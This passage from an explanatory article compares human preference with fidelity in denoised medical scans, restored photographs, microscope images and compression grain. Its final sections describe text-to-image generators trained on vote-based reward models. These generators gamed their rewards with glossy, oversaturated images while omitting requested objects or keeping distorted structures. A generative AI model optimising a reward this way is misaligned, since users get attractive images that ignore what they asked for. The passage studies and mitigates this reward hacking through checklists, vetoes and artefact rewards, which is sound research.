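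The physician's comments in the scintigraphy study do not show which of these happened. The physician sometimes praised the lower noise, but at other times said that the edges of the vertebrae or the discs between them were easier to see, which suggests that denoising had uncovered real anatomy. But the totals imply that the physician chose the denoised image in nearly 80% of comparisons at 80% and 90% of the full dose. At 90%, denoising did not bring the images significantly closer to the full-dose scan by either fidelity measure, so the physician may simply have liked the smoothness.

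Bouzianis and colleagues warn that these preferences do not imply better diagnostic accuracy and "may reflect perceptual bias". They did not test lesion detection. They argue that the images remain clinically useful because the two scoring physicians reported equivalent diagnostic confidence in them. But the equivalence test allowed a difference of up to one point on a five-point scale, which is the distance between "confident" and "neutral". Confidence is also the physicians' own estimate of their performance, and the speech-timing experiment in the first section showed how wrong such estimates can be.

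### Denoising helps people find lesions in phantoms

When researchers measure detection in phantoms, deep-learning reconstruction usually does well. In a 2022 experiment, Njølstad and colleagues scanned a model of the upper abdomen at five doses and had ten radiologists, eight medical physicists and two radiographers each make 600 forced choices. Compared with filtered back projection, the strongest deep-learning setting raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points at the lowest dose and 12.3 at the next lowest, but by only 2.3 at the highest. It also beat iterative reconstruction at the three lowest doses. The researchers estimated that a hospital using deep-learning reconstruction could cut the dose by 55% compared with filtered back projection, or by 42% compared with iterative reconstruction, without making the simulated lesions harder to detect.

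The lesions in that phantom lay in a uniform background, which makes them easier to separate from noise. Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic background in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*. They took a CT image of a young woman's neck, inserted a faint lesion 1 cm wide in one of eight places, and 3D-printed the results as solid phantoms. Thirteen radiologists looked at 936 images each. The area under the ROC curve was 0.671 for filtered back projection, 0.696 for iterative reconstruction and 0.724 for deep learning.

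Most of this gain came from the lowest doses. At 0.5 milligrays (mGy, a unit of radiation dose), the area was 0.725 with deep learning and 0.621 with filtered back projection. At 3.1 mGy the two were almost equal, at 0.690 and 0.697. Bellmann and colleagues attribute the small effect of dose to the surrounding anatomy. A lesion among muscles and blood vessels can be hard to spot even in an image with little noise.

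The readers also had to mark where the lesion was. When only correctly placed marks counted, the areas were much smaller (0.313, 0.338 and 0.407) but in the same order, so it is unlikely that deep learning merely made readers more confident. These two experiments are evidence that a smoother scan isn't necessarily less useful. Neither measured which images readers preferred, but anyone who preferred the strongest setting in the abdominal phantom would have chosen the one that worked best.

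### Patients' livers

In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) then tested the same deep-learning system on patients. They scanned 44 people with known liver metastases (tumours that had spread from a cancer elsewhere) at three doses during a single injection of contrast agent. Two radiologists with more than 20 years of experience searched the scans without knowing the dose or reconstruction method. A lesion counted as found if at least one of them marked it with at least moderate confidence. Of the 348 lesions of up to 20 mm, 233 were 10 mm or smaller.

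| Average dose | Reconstruction | Noise in the liver | All 348 lesions found | 233 small lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Iterative | 11.2 HU | 83.0% | 185 |
| 100% | Deep learning | 7.0 HU | 83.0% | 184 |
| 54% | Iterative | 13.5 HU | 63.8% | 130 |
| 54% | Deep learning | 8.1 HU | 65.2% | 128 |
| 36% | Iterative | 15.4 HU | 57.8% | 102 |
| 36% | Deep learning | 8.8 HU | 58.9% | 105 |

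At each dose, deep learning removed a lot of noise but had almost no effect on how many lesions the radiologists found. Lowering the dose greatly reduced that number. The low-dose deep-learning scans had less noise than the standard-dose iterative scans (8.8 HU against 11.2 HU) and a better contrast-to-noise ratio, but the radiologists found 105 of the small lesions (45.1%) in them, compared with 185 (79.4%) in the standard-dose scans.

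A low-dose scan uses fewer photons, so it collects less information about the patient. Processing can make that information easier to see but can't add to it. Removing the grain also removes the most obvious sign that information is missing. Processing could help more in the phantom because the background was plain and readers knew that one of two images contained lesions. In a real liver, readers had to search the whole organ and tell lesions from blood vessels, bile ducts and patches of fat.

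The drop in detection may be a little smaller than it looks. A third radiologist used the standard-dose scans, along with earlier and later ones, to decide which lesions were real, and this favours the standard dose. The low-dose scans also came slightly later, when the contrast agent in the liver had faded by about 6 HU. The researchers think dose explains most of the drop, but they don't rule out an effect of timing. Neither problem affects the comparison of the two methods at the same dose.

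Results from other patient studies differ on whether deep learning improves detection at a fixed dose. Kanan, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, report that it does. The 2025 study describes two others, both with small samples. Caruso and colleagues found that readers detected 32 of 33 very small lesions with deep learning and 26 with iterative reconstruction. Cao and colleagues found no difference for 25 small lesions. There is reasonable evidence that deep learning sometimes helps and little sign that it makes detection much worse at the same dose, so the main danger is that hospitals will lower the dose because the scans still look good.

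### Better-looking scans with more missed lesions

Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) measured both how good scans looked and what radiologists found in them in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*. They scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer and liver metastases twice in the same breath hold, once at the standard dose and once at a dose about 65% lower. They reconstructed the standard-dose scans with filtered back projection and the lower-dose scans with deep learning. Three radiologists then searched both kinds of scan for lesions, classified what they found, rated their confidence, and scored image quality.

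The radiologists scored the low-dose deep-learning scans significantly higher for quality than the standard-dose scans. But they found only 47 of the 65 lesions of 5 mm or smaller in the low-dose scans, compared with 63 in the standard-dose scans. Their accuracy across all 161 lesions was also lower, at 67.1% compared with 80.1%. Detection of lesions larger than 5 mm didn't differ. When fidelity is measured by task performance, the same readers gave higher quality scores to the less faithful images. A reward model trained on these scores would give higher scores to the scans in which radiologists missed more lesions.

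The radiologists gave scores rather than choosing between images, but the gap in quality was clear enough that a forced choice would probably have gone the same way. A more important limitation is that the scans differed in both dose and reconstruction, so the experiment can't show that deep learning erased the 16 missing lesions. Going by the results of Njølstad and colleagues, the lower dose was probably the main cause, and the smoothing kept the loss from showing in the image.

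The radiologists rated the quality of the low-dose scans higher but reported lower confidence in the lesions on them, which suggests that they were partly aware of the problem. Their confidence in the lesions fell along with their accuracy, so their opinions would make better labels if the radiologists were asked about particular lesions rather than the image as a whole.

Higher ratings for a smoother scan may be harmless when the dose stays the same. *Low-Dose Abdominal CT for Evaluating Suspected Appendicitis*, a review, describes Park and colleagues' comparison of filtered back projection and iterative reconstruction in 107 patients who had low-dose scans. Radiologists gave the iterative images higher quality scores, but they were not notably better at diagnosing appendicitis with them and were no more confident. The ratings overstated the benefit of noise reduction, but they did not favour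 the worse scan.

### When radiologists prefer the original

Radiologists sometimes prefer original images to denoised ones. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, two radiologists rated three versions of each of 46 chest X-rays: the original, a copy with simulated low-dose noise, and a denoised version of that copy. They rated the originals highest, averaging 0.40 on a standardised scale, followed by the denoised images at 0.11 and the noisy ones at −0.60. This is also the order of fidelity, because the other two versions were made from the originals.

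The difference between originals and denoised images was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.029, against a threshold of 0.0167). Cohen and colleagues describe the two as statistically equivalent, but a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence, especially with two raters who agreed only moderately. They also point out that the radiologists sometimes mistook one kind for the other. However, the radiologists labelled 28.4% of originals as denoised but only 11.2% of denoised images as originals, so most denoised images did not pass for originals.

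The result may differ from the bone-scan result because a full-dose chest X-ray is already fairly clean, so smoothing can't improve on it as much as on a grainy reference.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses no X-rays, but it has a similar problem, because finer detail requires a longer scan or adds noise. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning Reconstruction* (Allen, Henze Bancroft and colleagues, 2023), four radiologists compared versions of breast scans from 19 patients, made with and without deep-learning processing. They preferred the processed version in 71 of 76 readings and the conventional version in 4, and had no preference in 1. They were not choosing smoothness over detail, because the processing also sharpened edges and they cited both lower noise and greater sharpness as reasons. The study did not measure lesion detection, and several of its authors worked for GE Healthcare, which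 makes the software.

The software in that study could remove all of the noise it estimated, but Allen and colleagues used the 75% setting, which is the maximum in the commercial version. They note advice against going to 100%, because some remaining noise preserves the look that radiologists expect. Radiologists have made similar complaints about CT. Njølstad and colleagues cite reports that iterative images look "blotchy" or "plastic", and that some readers noticed slight blurring of liver lesions under 5 mm at stronger deep-learning settings. The complaint about texture may partly reflect what radiologists are used to, but blurring affects detail that they need.

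### Telling a reversal from an imperfect reference

In both the liver and bone-scan studies, physicians preferred a denoised low-dose image to a full-dose one, but the two studies had different standards for faithfulness. In the liver study, the standard was the lesions themselves, since a small metastasis is there whether or not the full-dose scan is grainy. Radiologists gave higher marks to scans in which they missed more lesions, so their ratings conflicted with the scans' usefulness. In the bone-scan study, the only standard was the full-dose image, including its noise. The physician's choices show that this image is not the best possible picture of the patient, as the physics of counting photons already implies, but they do not show that the denoised version had lost anything that mattered.

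A reference image with little noise could separate the two possibilities. Researchers could make one by scanning a phantom with hot spots in known places for many times the normal exposure. They could then check whether the denoised image or the ordinary full-dose image was closer to it. If the denoised image was closer, the physician's preference would agree with fidelity. Researchers could also ask physicians to find the hot spots in both versions. A physician who preferred the denoised image but found fewer hot spots in it would show the same reversal as the radiologists in the liver study.

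## Photographs and microscope images where raters choose grain over smoothness

People comparing a blurred restoration of a photograph with a textured one usually pick the textured one, and in some experiments they preferred pictures with software-added noise. These results are the strongest evidence against a general preference for smoothness, but they don't show that people pick the more faithful photograph. In many of the comparisons, software had added texture that wasn't in the original, and the blurred version was probably closer to the original, pixel by pixel.

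### Why the most accurate guess is blurred

Suppose a program is restoring a damaged photograph and has to fill in a pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If it guesses g, its average squared error is

½g² + ½(1 − g)²

A guess of 0 or 1 gives an average error of 0.5, because it is right half the time and wrong the other half. A guess of 0.5 gives the lowest average, 0.25, so the best guess is grey even though the pixel is certainly not grey. If white had a probability of 80%, the best guess would be 0.8. Under squared error, the best guess is always the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

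The same thing happens to whole patterns. A photograph of a fence with alternating black and white lines, each one pixel wide, may be so degraded that the program can't determine whether the first line is black or white. The average of the two possible fences is a uniform grey patch. Hair, grass and fabric are harder versions of the same problem. A degraded photograph may clearly show grass but not where each blade lies, and the average of all the possible arrangements is a smooth green area.

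In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) filled a picture with 100 small images, chosen at random from about 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank squares, and added noise. The restoration with the lowest expected squared error was blurry, although the original digits were pure black and white.

They also tried picking the single most probable image for each square, which avoids averaging. As they increased the noise, more and more squares came out blank, even though most contained a digit. The blank square was by far the most common image in the collection, while the probability of a digit was spread over thousands of different drawings. When noise hid the digit, a blank square was therefore the most probable single image, so this method can lose detail without any blurring.

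### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli went on to prove that the problem is more general. They compared two properties of a restoration program. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between its outputs and the originals. Perceptual quality, as they use the term, is how closely its outputs as a group resemble natural images, regardless of whether any of them matches its original. They express this as a guessing game. An ideal observer sees one image and has to say whether it is natural or restored. The observer's chance of being right is

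p = ½ + ½d

where d is the total variation distance between the two groups of images. It is 0 if the program produces every kind of image exactly as often as it occurs naturally, and 1 if the two groups have nothing in common. A program that always returns a grey patch for the fence has d = 1, so the observer always catches it. If the program tosses a coin and returns one of the two striped fences, d = 0 and the observer can only guess.

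The trade-off is a curve that gives the best realism any program could achieve without exceeding a given distortion. Blau and Michaeli prove that this realism never gets worse as the permitted distortion rises, which is almost true by definition, since loosening a limit can't make the best achievable result worse. Their more substantial result is that minimising distortion can't be relied on to give realistic images, whichever measure of distortion is used. A measure may work for one particular combination of image type and damage, but some arbitrarily small change to that combination will make it fail. Replacing squared error with SSIM therefore doesn't remove the conflict, although they found it milder with measures that are sensitive to what an image shows.

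The theorem applies only when the damage has destroyed information. It constrains only programs that are already close to the best possible, so a bad program can still become both more accurate and more realistic.

Blau and Michaeli also showed that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error. A program that picks at random among the possible originals, according to their probabilities, is perfectly realistic and has exactly twice the minimum error. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 3 decibels.

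*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives an exact formula for the points in between, which it credits to Freirich and colleagues (2021):

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

Here P is the remaining distance from realism, measured by how far the output values would have to move to have the same distribution as natural ones. D* is the lowest possible squared error, and P* is the distance from realism of the blurred output that achieves it. The formula holds for P between 0 and P*. For the black-or-white pixel, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5:

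| Program's output | Distance from realism | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 0.25 or 0.75, at random | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 0 or 1, at random | 0.00 | 0.5000 |

Going halfway from the blurred output to full realism adds 0.0625 to the error, and going the rest of the way adds another 0.1875. A rater who rejects the blurred output for a slightly more realistic one may therefore be giving up very little accuracy.

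Real programs show the same pattern. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs and scored their realism automatically. None combined very low error with high realism. The most realistic programs had nearly 1.4 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, which means nearly twice the squared error, close to the increase in the theorem.

*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) adds task performance as a third goal and proves that a program can't in general minimise distortion, unnaturalness and classification errors all at once.

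These theorems don't predict what people will choose, so we need experiments to find out whether raters prefer realism to accuracy. In the theorems, "perceptual quality" means resemblance to natural images, but some people may like pictures that look better than natural ones, such as the glossy generated images in the next section.

### Raters who choose invented texture

In super-resolution, a program enlarges a small photograph and fills in detail that the small version doesn't contain. In *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025) enlarged 312 test images from five collections fourfold with each of seven programs. They showed people two versions of an image side by side, in a dark room on a calibrated screen, and asked which had better perceptual quality. At least 15 people judged each pair, and the researchers turned the choices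 into scores with the simplest form of Thurstone's model.

They compared people's scores with PSNR, SSIM and two newer measures of closeness to the original, LPIPS and DISTS, which compare features that a neural network extracts from the images. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and people's preferences, where a positive number means that people tended to prefer the more faithful version:

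| Test images | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIV2K | −0.079 | −0.348 | 0.415 | 0.610 |
| RealSR | −0.116 | −0.220 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| DRealSR | −0.355 | −0.354 | −0.141 | −0.102 |
| Set5 and Set14 | −0.204 | −0.321 | 0.282 | 0.403 |

In every collection, people tended to prefer versions that were less faithful by PSNR and SSIM, though the correlations are modest and the one for PSNR on DIV2K is close to zero. The measures did worse at identifying people's favourite. SSIM ranked it first for only 2% to 6% of the images, while a random choice among the seven programs would be right about 14% of the time. Su and colleagues attribute this to the averaging problem: the two measures give high scores to smooth outputs, and people prefer textured ones.

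People favoured the more faithful version, as measured by LPIPS and DISTS, in two of the four rows and showed almost no preference either way in RealSR. So the same choices can count as preference reversals or as good judgements of fidelity, depending on the measure. Su and colleagues suggest that these two measures did poorly on RealSR and DRealSR partly because of the quality of RealSR's original photographs and the very large size of DRealSR's images.

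The originals were also among the options, and on average they scored higher than the output of any program, so people did not dislike fidelity itself. The exceptions were mostly in collections with poor originals. Restored versions beat the original for more than half of the images in Set5 and Set14, but for only a small share of the DIV2K photographs, which are generally of high quality. A physician who prefers a denoised bone scan to a grainy full-dose one may likewise be reacting to a poor original.

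Raters also penalised some invented details. One program turned part of a white cloud into a seagull's wing, and the mistake strongly affected people's judgements even though it covered only a small area. They could spot it without seeing the original because it looked wrong. But when two restorations differ only in how the grass or bricks are arranged, a rater who can't see the original can't tell which is right, and may reasonably choose the one that looks more like real grass or brick.

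Whether the error matters depends on how the photograph is used. Nobody is likely to need the exact position of a blade of grass, but someone may need to read the number on a door. If a digit is blurred, the viewer can tell that the photograph doesn't contain the answer. A sharp but wrong digit hides that fact, just as smoothing a low-dose scan hides how little information it contains. Su and colleagues found that automatic quality scores computed without the original often fail to detect altered lettering and can be higher for the version with more texture. Human raters who can't see the original have the same disadvantage if the altered letters are plausible.

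### Putting noise back after compression

Compression is an even clearer case, because the software deliberately adds random texture. Khasanova, Wassenberg and Alakuijala (2018) worked with PIK, an image format intended to replace JPEG. At strong compression settings, PIK removed fine detail and made photographs look unnaturally smooth. To fix this, they measured the noise in the original before compression, stored a short description of it, and generated new noise of the same strength when someone opened the file.

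The amount of noise in a photograph varies with brightness, so a single number would not describe it. The software looks for patches without edges or texture, measures the noise in each, and fits the curve

noise = α × brightness^γ + β

It needs to store only α, β and γ, which take a few bytes regardless of image size. The new noise has about the right strength in dark and bright areas, but its specks fall in different places from the original ones.

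Khasanova and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 15 people. In the first, people saw 15 pairs of compressed images, each with a smooth version and one with added noise, and often chose the noisy version as higher in quality. In the second, they also saw the original and were asked which version was more authentic. They usually chose the noisy one.

Pixel error would probably favor the smooth copy in this second choice. Suppose the grain in the original has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, and compression removes only the grain. The smooth copy then has a root-mean-square error of 5. Adding new grain of the same strength raises the error to √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, because the old specks are still missing and the new ones are in the wrong places. The squared error doubles, as in Blau and Michaeli's theorem. Yet people who could see the original called the version with new grain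 more authentic, so they were evidently not comparing individual specks.

The third experiment suggests that they were comparing the amount of grain in each image with the amount in the original. People adjusted the noise in 19 compressed images until each looked as close as possible to its original, choosing from 20 levels that ranged from no noise to more than twice the software's estimate. The median choice was close to the estimate, and very few people chose no noise at all, so they were fairly good judges of how much grain the original had. If fidelity means having the right amount and kind of texture, they chose the more faithful version.

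These experiments were small and tested well-chosen noise, not noise in general. An expert set the noise levels for the first two. Before adding noise, the researchers also softened the block edges left by compression. If they did not do the same to the smooth copies, raters may have preferred the noisy ones partly because they had fewer block edges. People wanted more noise in highly textured images than the software suggested, and less on shiny surfaces, where they expected none.

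Later work with far more raters supports the second experiment's result. *Drop-In Perceptual Optimization for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Özyılkan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that people who could see the reference chose textured renderings of 3D scenes 2.3 times as often as smoother ones with higher PSNR and SSIM. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) also showed raters the original, a method discussed in a later section.

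### Film grain in video

Video engineers now use the same idea for film grain, the speckled texture of photographic film. Grain is random, so a compressor can't predict it from the surrounding picture or the previous frame, and storing it takes a lot of data. *A Technical Overview of AV1* (2020) describes how the AV1 video format avoids storing the grain itself. The producer removes the grain before compression and sends parameters that describe it. The viewer's device uses these parameters to generate a patch of artificial grain, then adds 32-by-32-pixel blocks from random positions in the patch to the picture just before display.

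Film grain counts as noise by the definition in the first section, because it comes from the film stock and not from the actors or scenery, but film-makers may want it. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (Song and Rodríguez Muñoz, 2026) cites an account of the finishing of *Oppenheimer* in which the company FotoKem describes grain as part of the film's distinctive texture. If the reference is the film as its makers intended it, a smooth copy is missing part of it, even if every face and building is intact.

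Song and Rodríguez Muñoz built a model that generates both camera noise and film grain, and their tests show how to measure the fidelity of a random texture. The tests compare how often the noise reaches each strength in areas of similar brightness in the real and artificial versions. They also compare how strongly neighbouring pixels vary together, which captures the size of the grain. Two frames can match perfectly on both measures with no specks in the same place. The artificial frame would score no better on pixel error than the compressed photographs with added noise.

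AV1's grain feature is only weak evidence about viewers' tastes. Its designers had a strong practical reason to remove grain, which takes a lot of data to store, and the artificial grain restores a look that film-makers chose. Viewers might or might not choose it themselves in a blind comparison with a clean picture.

### Microscopists who chose the gentler denoiser

Electron microscopists face the radiologist's problem in a more extreme form. A transmission electron microscope forms an image by passing electrons through a thin sample, which damages the sample. Using fewer electrons reduces the damage but makes the image noisier. Channing, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy*, point out that nobody can record a clean reference image, because doing so would degrade the sample.

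Channing and colleagues compared two denoisers. Noise2Void is trained only on noisy images, and they describe its smoothing as overly aggressive. Their own program, CIMP GAN, redraws the image as if the microscope had used a stronger beam and spent longer on each point. It learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network, which is trained to distinguish its outputs from real microscope images. Blau and Michaeli recommend this kind of training as a way to approach the best possible combinations of accuracy and realism.

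Five experimental microscopists took part in a blind comparison using 200 small image patches. On the rating page, *Denoising A/B Judging*, they saw the raw image above the two denoised versions and answered the question, "Which denoised image would you rather work with?" They chose the CIMP GAN version in 341 of 486 judgements, or 70.2%.

Channing and colleagues also measured how much each program changed 100 other images:

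| Measure, relative to the raw image | CIMP GAN | Noise2Void |
|---|---|---|
| Edge magnitude kept | 79% | 36% |
| Gradient correlation | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Reduction in fine-scale power | about 1.8-fold | about 12-fold |
| Reduction in coarse-scale power | about 1.5-fold | almost none |

Edge magnitude is the total strength of the changes in brightness between neighbouring points. Gradient correlation measures whether those changes are in the same places as in the raw image. CIMP GAN, the microscopists' favourite, kept more than twice as much edge magnitude as Noise2Void. But Noise2Void was more faithful on other measures, keeping the edges closer to their original positions and the broad pattern of light and dark almost unchanged.

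Neither edge measure can show which output is closer to the sample, because both compare outputs with the noisy raw image. Noise also creates changes in brightness, so some of the 79% may be leftover grain. Simulated images, in which researchers know where every atom is, could provide a more reliable reference, as phantoms do for medical scans.

The preference is also less certain than one would expect from 486 judgements, because only five microscopists made them. One made 200 and another only 36, though this did not distort the total, since the average of the five individual rates is also about 70%. Four of the microscopists chose CIMP GAN between 68.5% and 85.5% of the time, while the fifth chose it 50.7% of the time, no different from chance. Treating the five people as the sample, instead of their 486 judgements, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 86%. When at least three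 of them judged the same patch, they were unanimous only about half the time.

Noise2Void also left checkerboard marks on its outputs. Some raters recognised "the one with cross artefacts", so the comparison was not fully blind, and they may have been rejecting the marks rather than the smoothness. Although Noise2Void removed far more fine variation, some raters described its images as sharper but less realistic, and as better when the raw image already had a strong signal. Their comments fit a preference for realistic images better than a liking for grain, and a smooth denoiser that left no marks might have won more votes.

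## Image generators trained on human votes

An image generated from a text prompt has no original to compare it with, unlike an enlarged or compressed photograph. Fidelity here means both realism and agreement with the prompt. An image is realistic if it could pass for a real photograph, or for a real drawing if the user asked for one. People can judge realism at a glance, but to judge agreement they have to check the image against the prompt detail by detail, and a quick vote doesn't require this.

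### From votes to a tuned generator

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind. The researchers work at Arena, a company whose website shows users images from two unnamed generators and lets them vote for the better one. They used about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators, after removing careless voters and poor prompts.

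They first used the Bradley–Terry loss from the first section to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model that reads both text and images, as a reward model that gives each image a single score. During training they randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and added faint noise, so that the score would depend less on such surface properties. Changes this small would not remove a strong preference for vivid colour from the votes.

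They then tuned a generator, FLUX.2-dev, an open model from the company Black Forest Labs. In each training step, it made 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The software compared each image's reward with the average for its prompt and turned the difference into a weight:

weight = ½ + A/10

where A is the difference in standard deviations, limited to the range from −5 to 5. An average image gets a weight of 0.5, and an image one standard deviation above average gets 0.6. Training moves the generator towards images with weights above 0.5 and away from those with weights below it. Nobody votes at this stage. The reward model stands in for the voters, and it scores images that none of them has seen.

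### Why the votes needed a checklist

Training on the preference score alone did not work well. Ban and colleagues compared tuned generators with the untuned one on 1,000 prompts, using the AI models Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) and GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) as judges. Gemini chose the preference-trained generator's images 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose them 41.7%. When Gemini judged only agreement with the prompt, this generator won less than half the time and got worse as training went on, although its images looked at least as attractive as before.

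Ban and colleagues blame the use of a single score, in which a gain in attractiveness can make up for a missing object. Because attractiveness is easier to improve, the generator can raise its score while leaving out more and more of what the user asked for.

A second score was added for faithfulness to the prompt. An AI model turned each of 10,000 training prompts into an average of 18 yes/no questions, and another model answered them for each image. One prompt asked for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its 16 questions include whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. An image without skulls fails all three and can score at most 13 out of 16.

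The software puts the scores on a common scale and adds them. Suppose an image is 1.2 standard deviations above average in preference but 1.5 below average in faithfulness. Its preference score alone would make it an image to imitate, but its total score is −0.3.

A generator can also raise its faithfulness score by making everything obvious, because it then passes more questions. One user wanted children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added a third score, for leaving out things the user didn't want. When they applied it to every prompt, the generator reduced backgrounds to flat white, so they used it only for the roughly 3,100 prompts that an AI classifier marked as strict.

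They then examined 205 images on which this generator had failed and found two recurring faults. It added unrequested garbled text, and it made illustrations look more like cinematic photographs, even when the prompt named an illustrator's style. They built a detector for each fault and used it as a veto. If a detector fires, a positive preference score drops to zero, while a negative one stays as it is. Images get no bonus for passing the detectors. When they tried rewarding images for passing instead, the win rate according to Gemini was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

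These are the win rates against the untuned generator, using the reward model trained on Arena votes:

| Scores used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus unwanted additions on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
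| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The generator trained on faithfulness alone did worst, with washed-out detail and missing scenery, so the checklist was not a substitute for the votes. The veto made the generator better at some things and worse at others, without raising its overall win rate. Averaging the parameters of the two generators gave the best result. Ban and colleagues ran each version only once and reported its best checkpoint (saved copy) out of five, so differences of a point or two mean little.

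### The "AI look"

Users complained about the look of generated images long before this system. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* lists waxy skin, flat or overly smooth textures and generic compositions as signs of the "AI look", and LoraAI's *FLUX 1 Krea* adds heavily blurred backgrounds. The complaint about blur is about how often generators produce it, since a camera can also blur a background and a single such picture may be realistic.

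Waxy skin in generated images resembles the over-smoothed photographs of earlier sections but has a different cause. A denoiser removes pores that the camera recorded, while a generator has no recording to alter. By the definitions used here, waxy skin is a failure of realism, and also of prompt-following if the user asked for an ordinary snapshot.

Some developers now advertise the absence of this look. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents a model developed with the start-up Krea AI as overcoming the "oversaturated 'AI look'". In its July 2025 release statement, reproduced in The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*, the company also promises "no blown-out highlights", meaning no bright areas that have turned pure white. The developers distilled the model from an earlier one, Krea 1, by training it to imitate that model's output. They call it "opinionated" because they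 aimed for a particular, curated style as well as accuracy. Choosing a style this way avoids the compromise that comes from pooling many people's votes, but it replaces the voters' taste with the developers'.

These statements are marketing, so they are better evidence that customers dislike the look than that the new model avoids it. They also don't show that human votes caused the look. A generator could learn to produce glossy skin from the advertising and stock photographs in its training data before anyone votes on its output. Researchers have to compare the same generator before and after preference training to find out what that training adds.

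### Vivid colours and distorted rackets

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without getting better at what the scores were meant to measure. The researchers compared several rewards by training the image generator Janus-Pro separately on each. One was the Human Preference Score (HPS), a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Another used an object detector to check whether the requested objects were present, and a third used a model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

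Each reward mostly improved what it measured. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, but these became over-saturated and unrealistic, and the detector's score fell. The results deteriorated so badly after about 1,200 steps that Hong and colleagues cut the HPS curves off there. Training on the other two rewards produced plainer scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower attractiveness scores.

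All the rewards let structural faults through, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for which people had identified one image with such faults and one without, and checked which image each reward model scored higher:

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
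|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

Random guessing would usually get between 43% and 57% of the pairs right. HPS got 53%, which is no better than chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse than chance, so training on them could encourage faults. The object detector usually gave both images the same score because it still classifies a bent racket as a racket.

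Hong and colleagues then built an extra reward, ArtifactReward, by asking a small vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and using the probability of "no" as the score. They used about 200 labelled images to refine the question's wording automatically. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, though it had the advantage of being designed for exactly this task.

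They also had GPT-4o score the generators' images from 0 to 1 on a separate set of prompts. Janus-Pro comes in two sizes, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Generator and training | Agreement with prompt | Realism | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untuned | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 7B, untuned | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
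| 7B, HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

HPS training made the larger generator's images more attractive but less realistic, as one would expect if the reward favours glossy images. It improved the smaller generator on all three measures. The smaller generator started out much worse, so it could improve on all of them together, just as a poor restoration program can become both more accurate and more realistic. Adding ArtifactReward made images from both generators more realistic but somewhat less attractive, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

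### A chef's hat with a chef

An image can also get a high preference score without following the prompt. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 500 steps using HPSv3, a later version of HPS, as the reward model. When they asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, the generator added an unrequested person and got details of the prompt wrong, yet HPSv3 gave the image a high score. Kao and colleagues report that reward models of this type tend to overvalue bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and pictures centred on people.

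Their alternative is a list of written rules. An AI model generates rules that could explain people's choices in 256 pairs of images. A statistical procedure keeps the rules that best predict the choices and gives each one a weight. An image's reward is the weighted sum of its scores on these rules, so a developer can see which rule it failed. In the chef's-hat example, the image with the extra person scored well on visual quality and badly on prompt details and structure.

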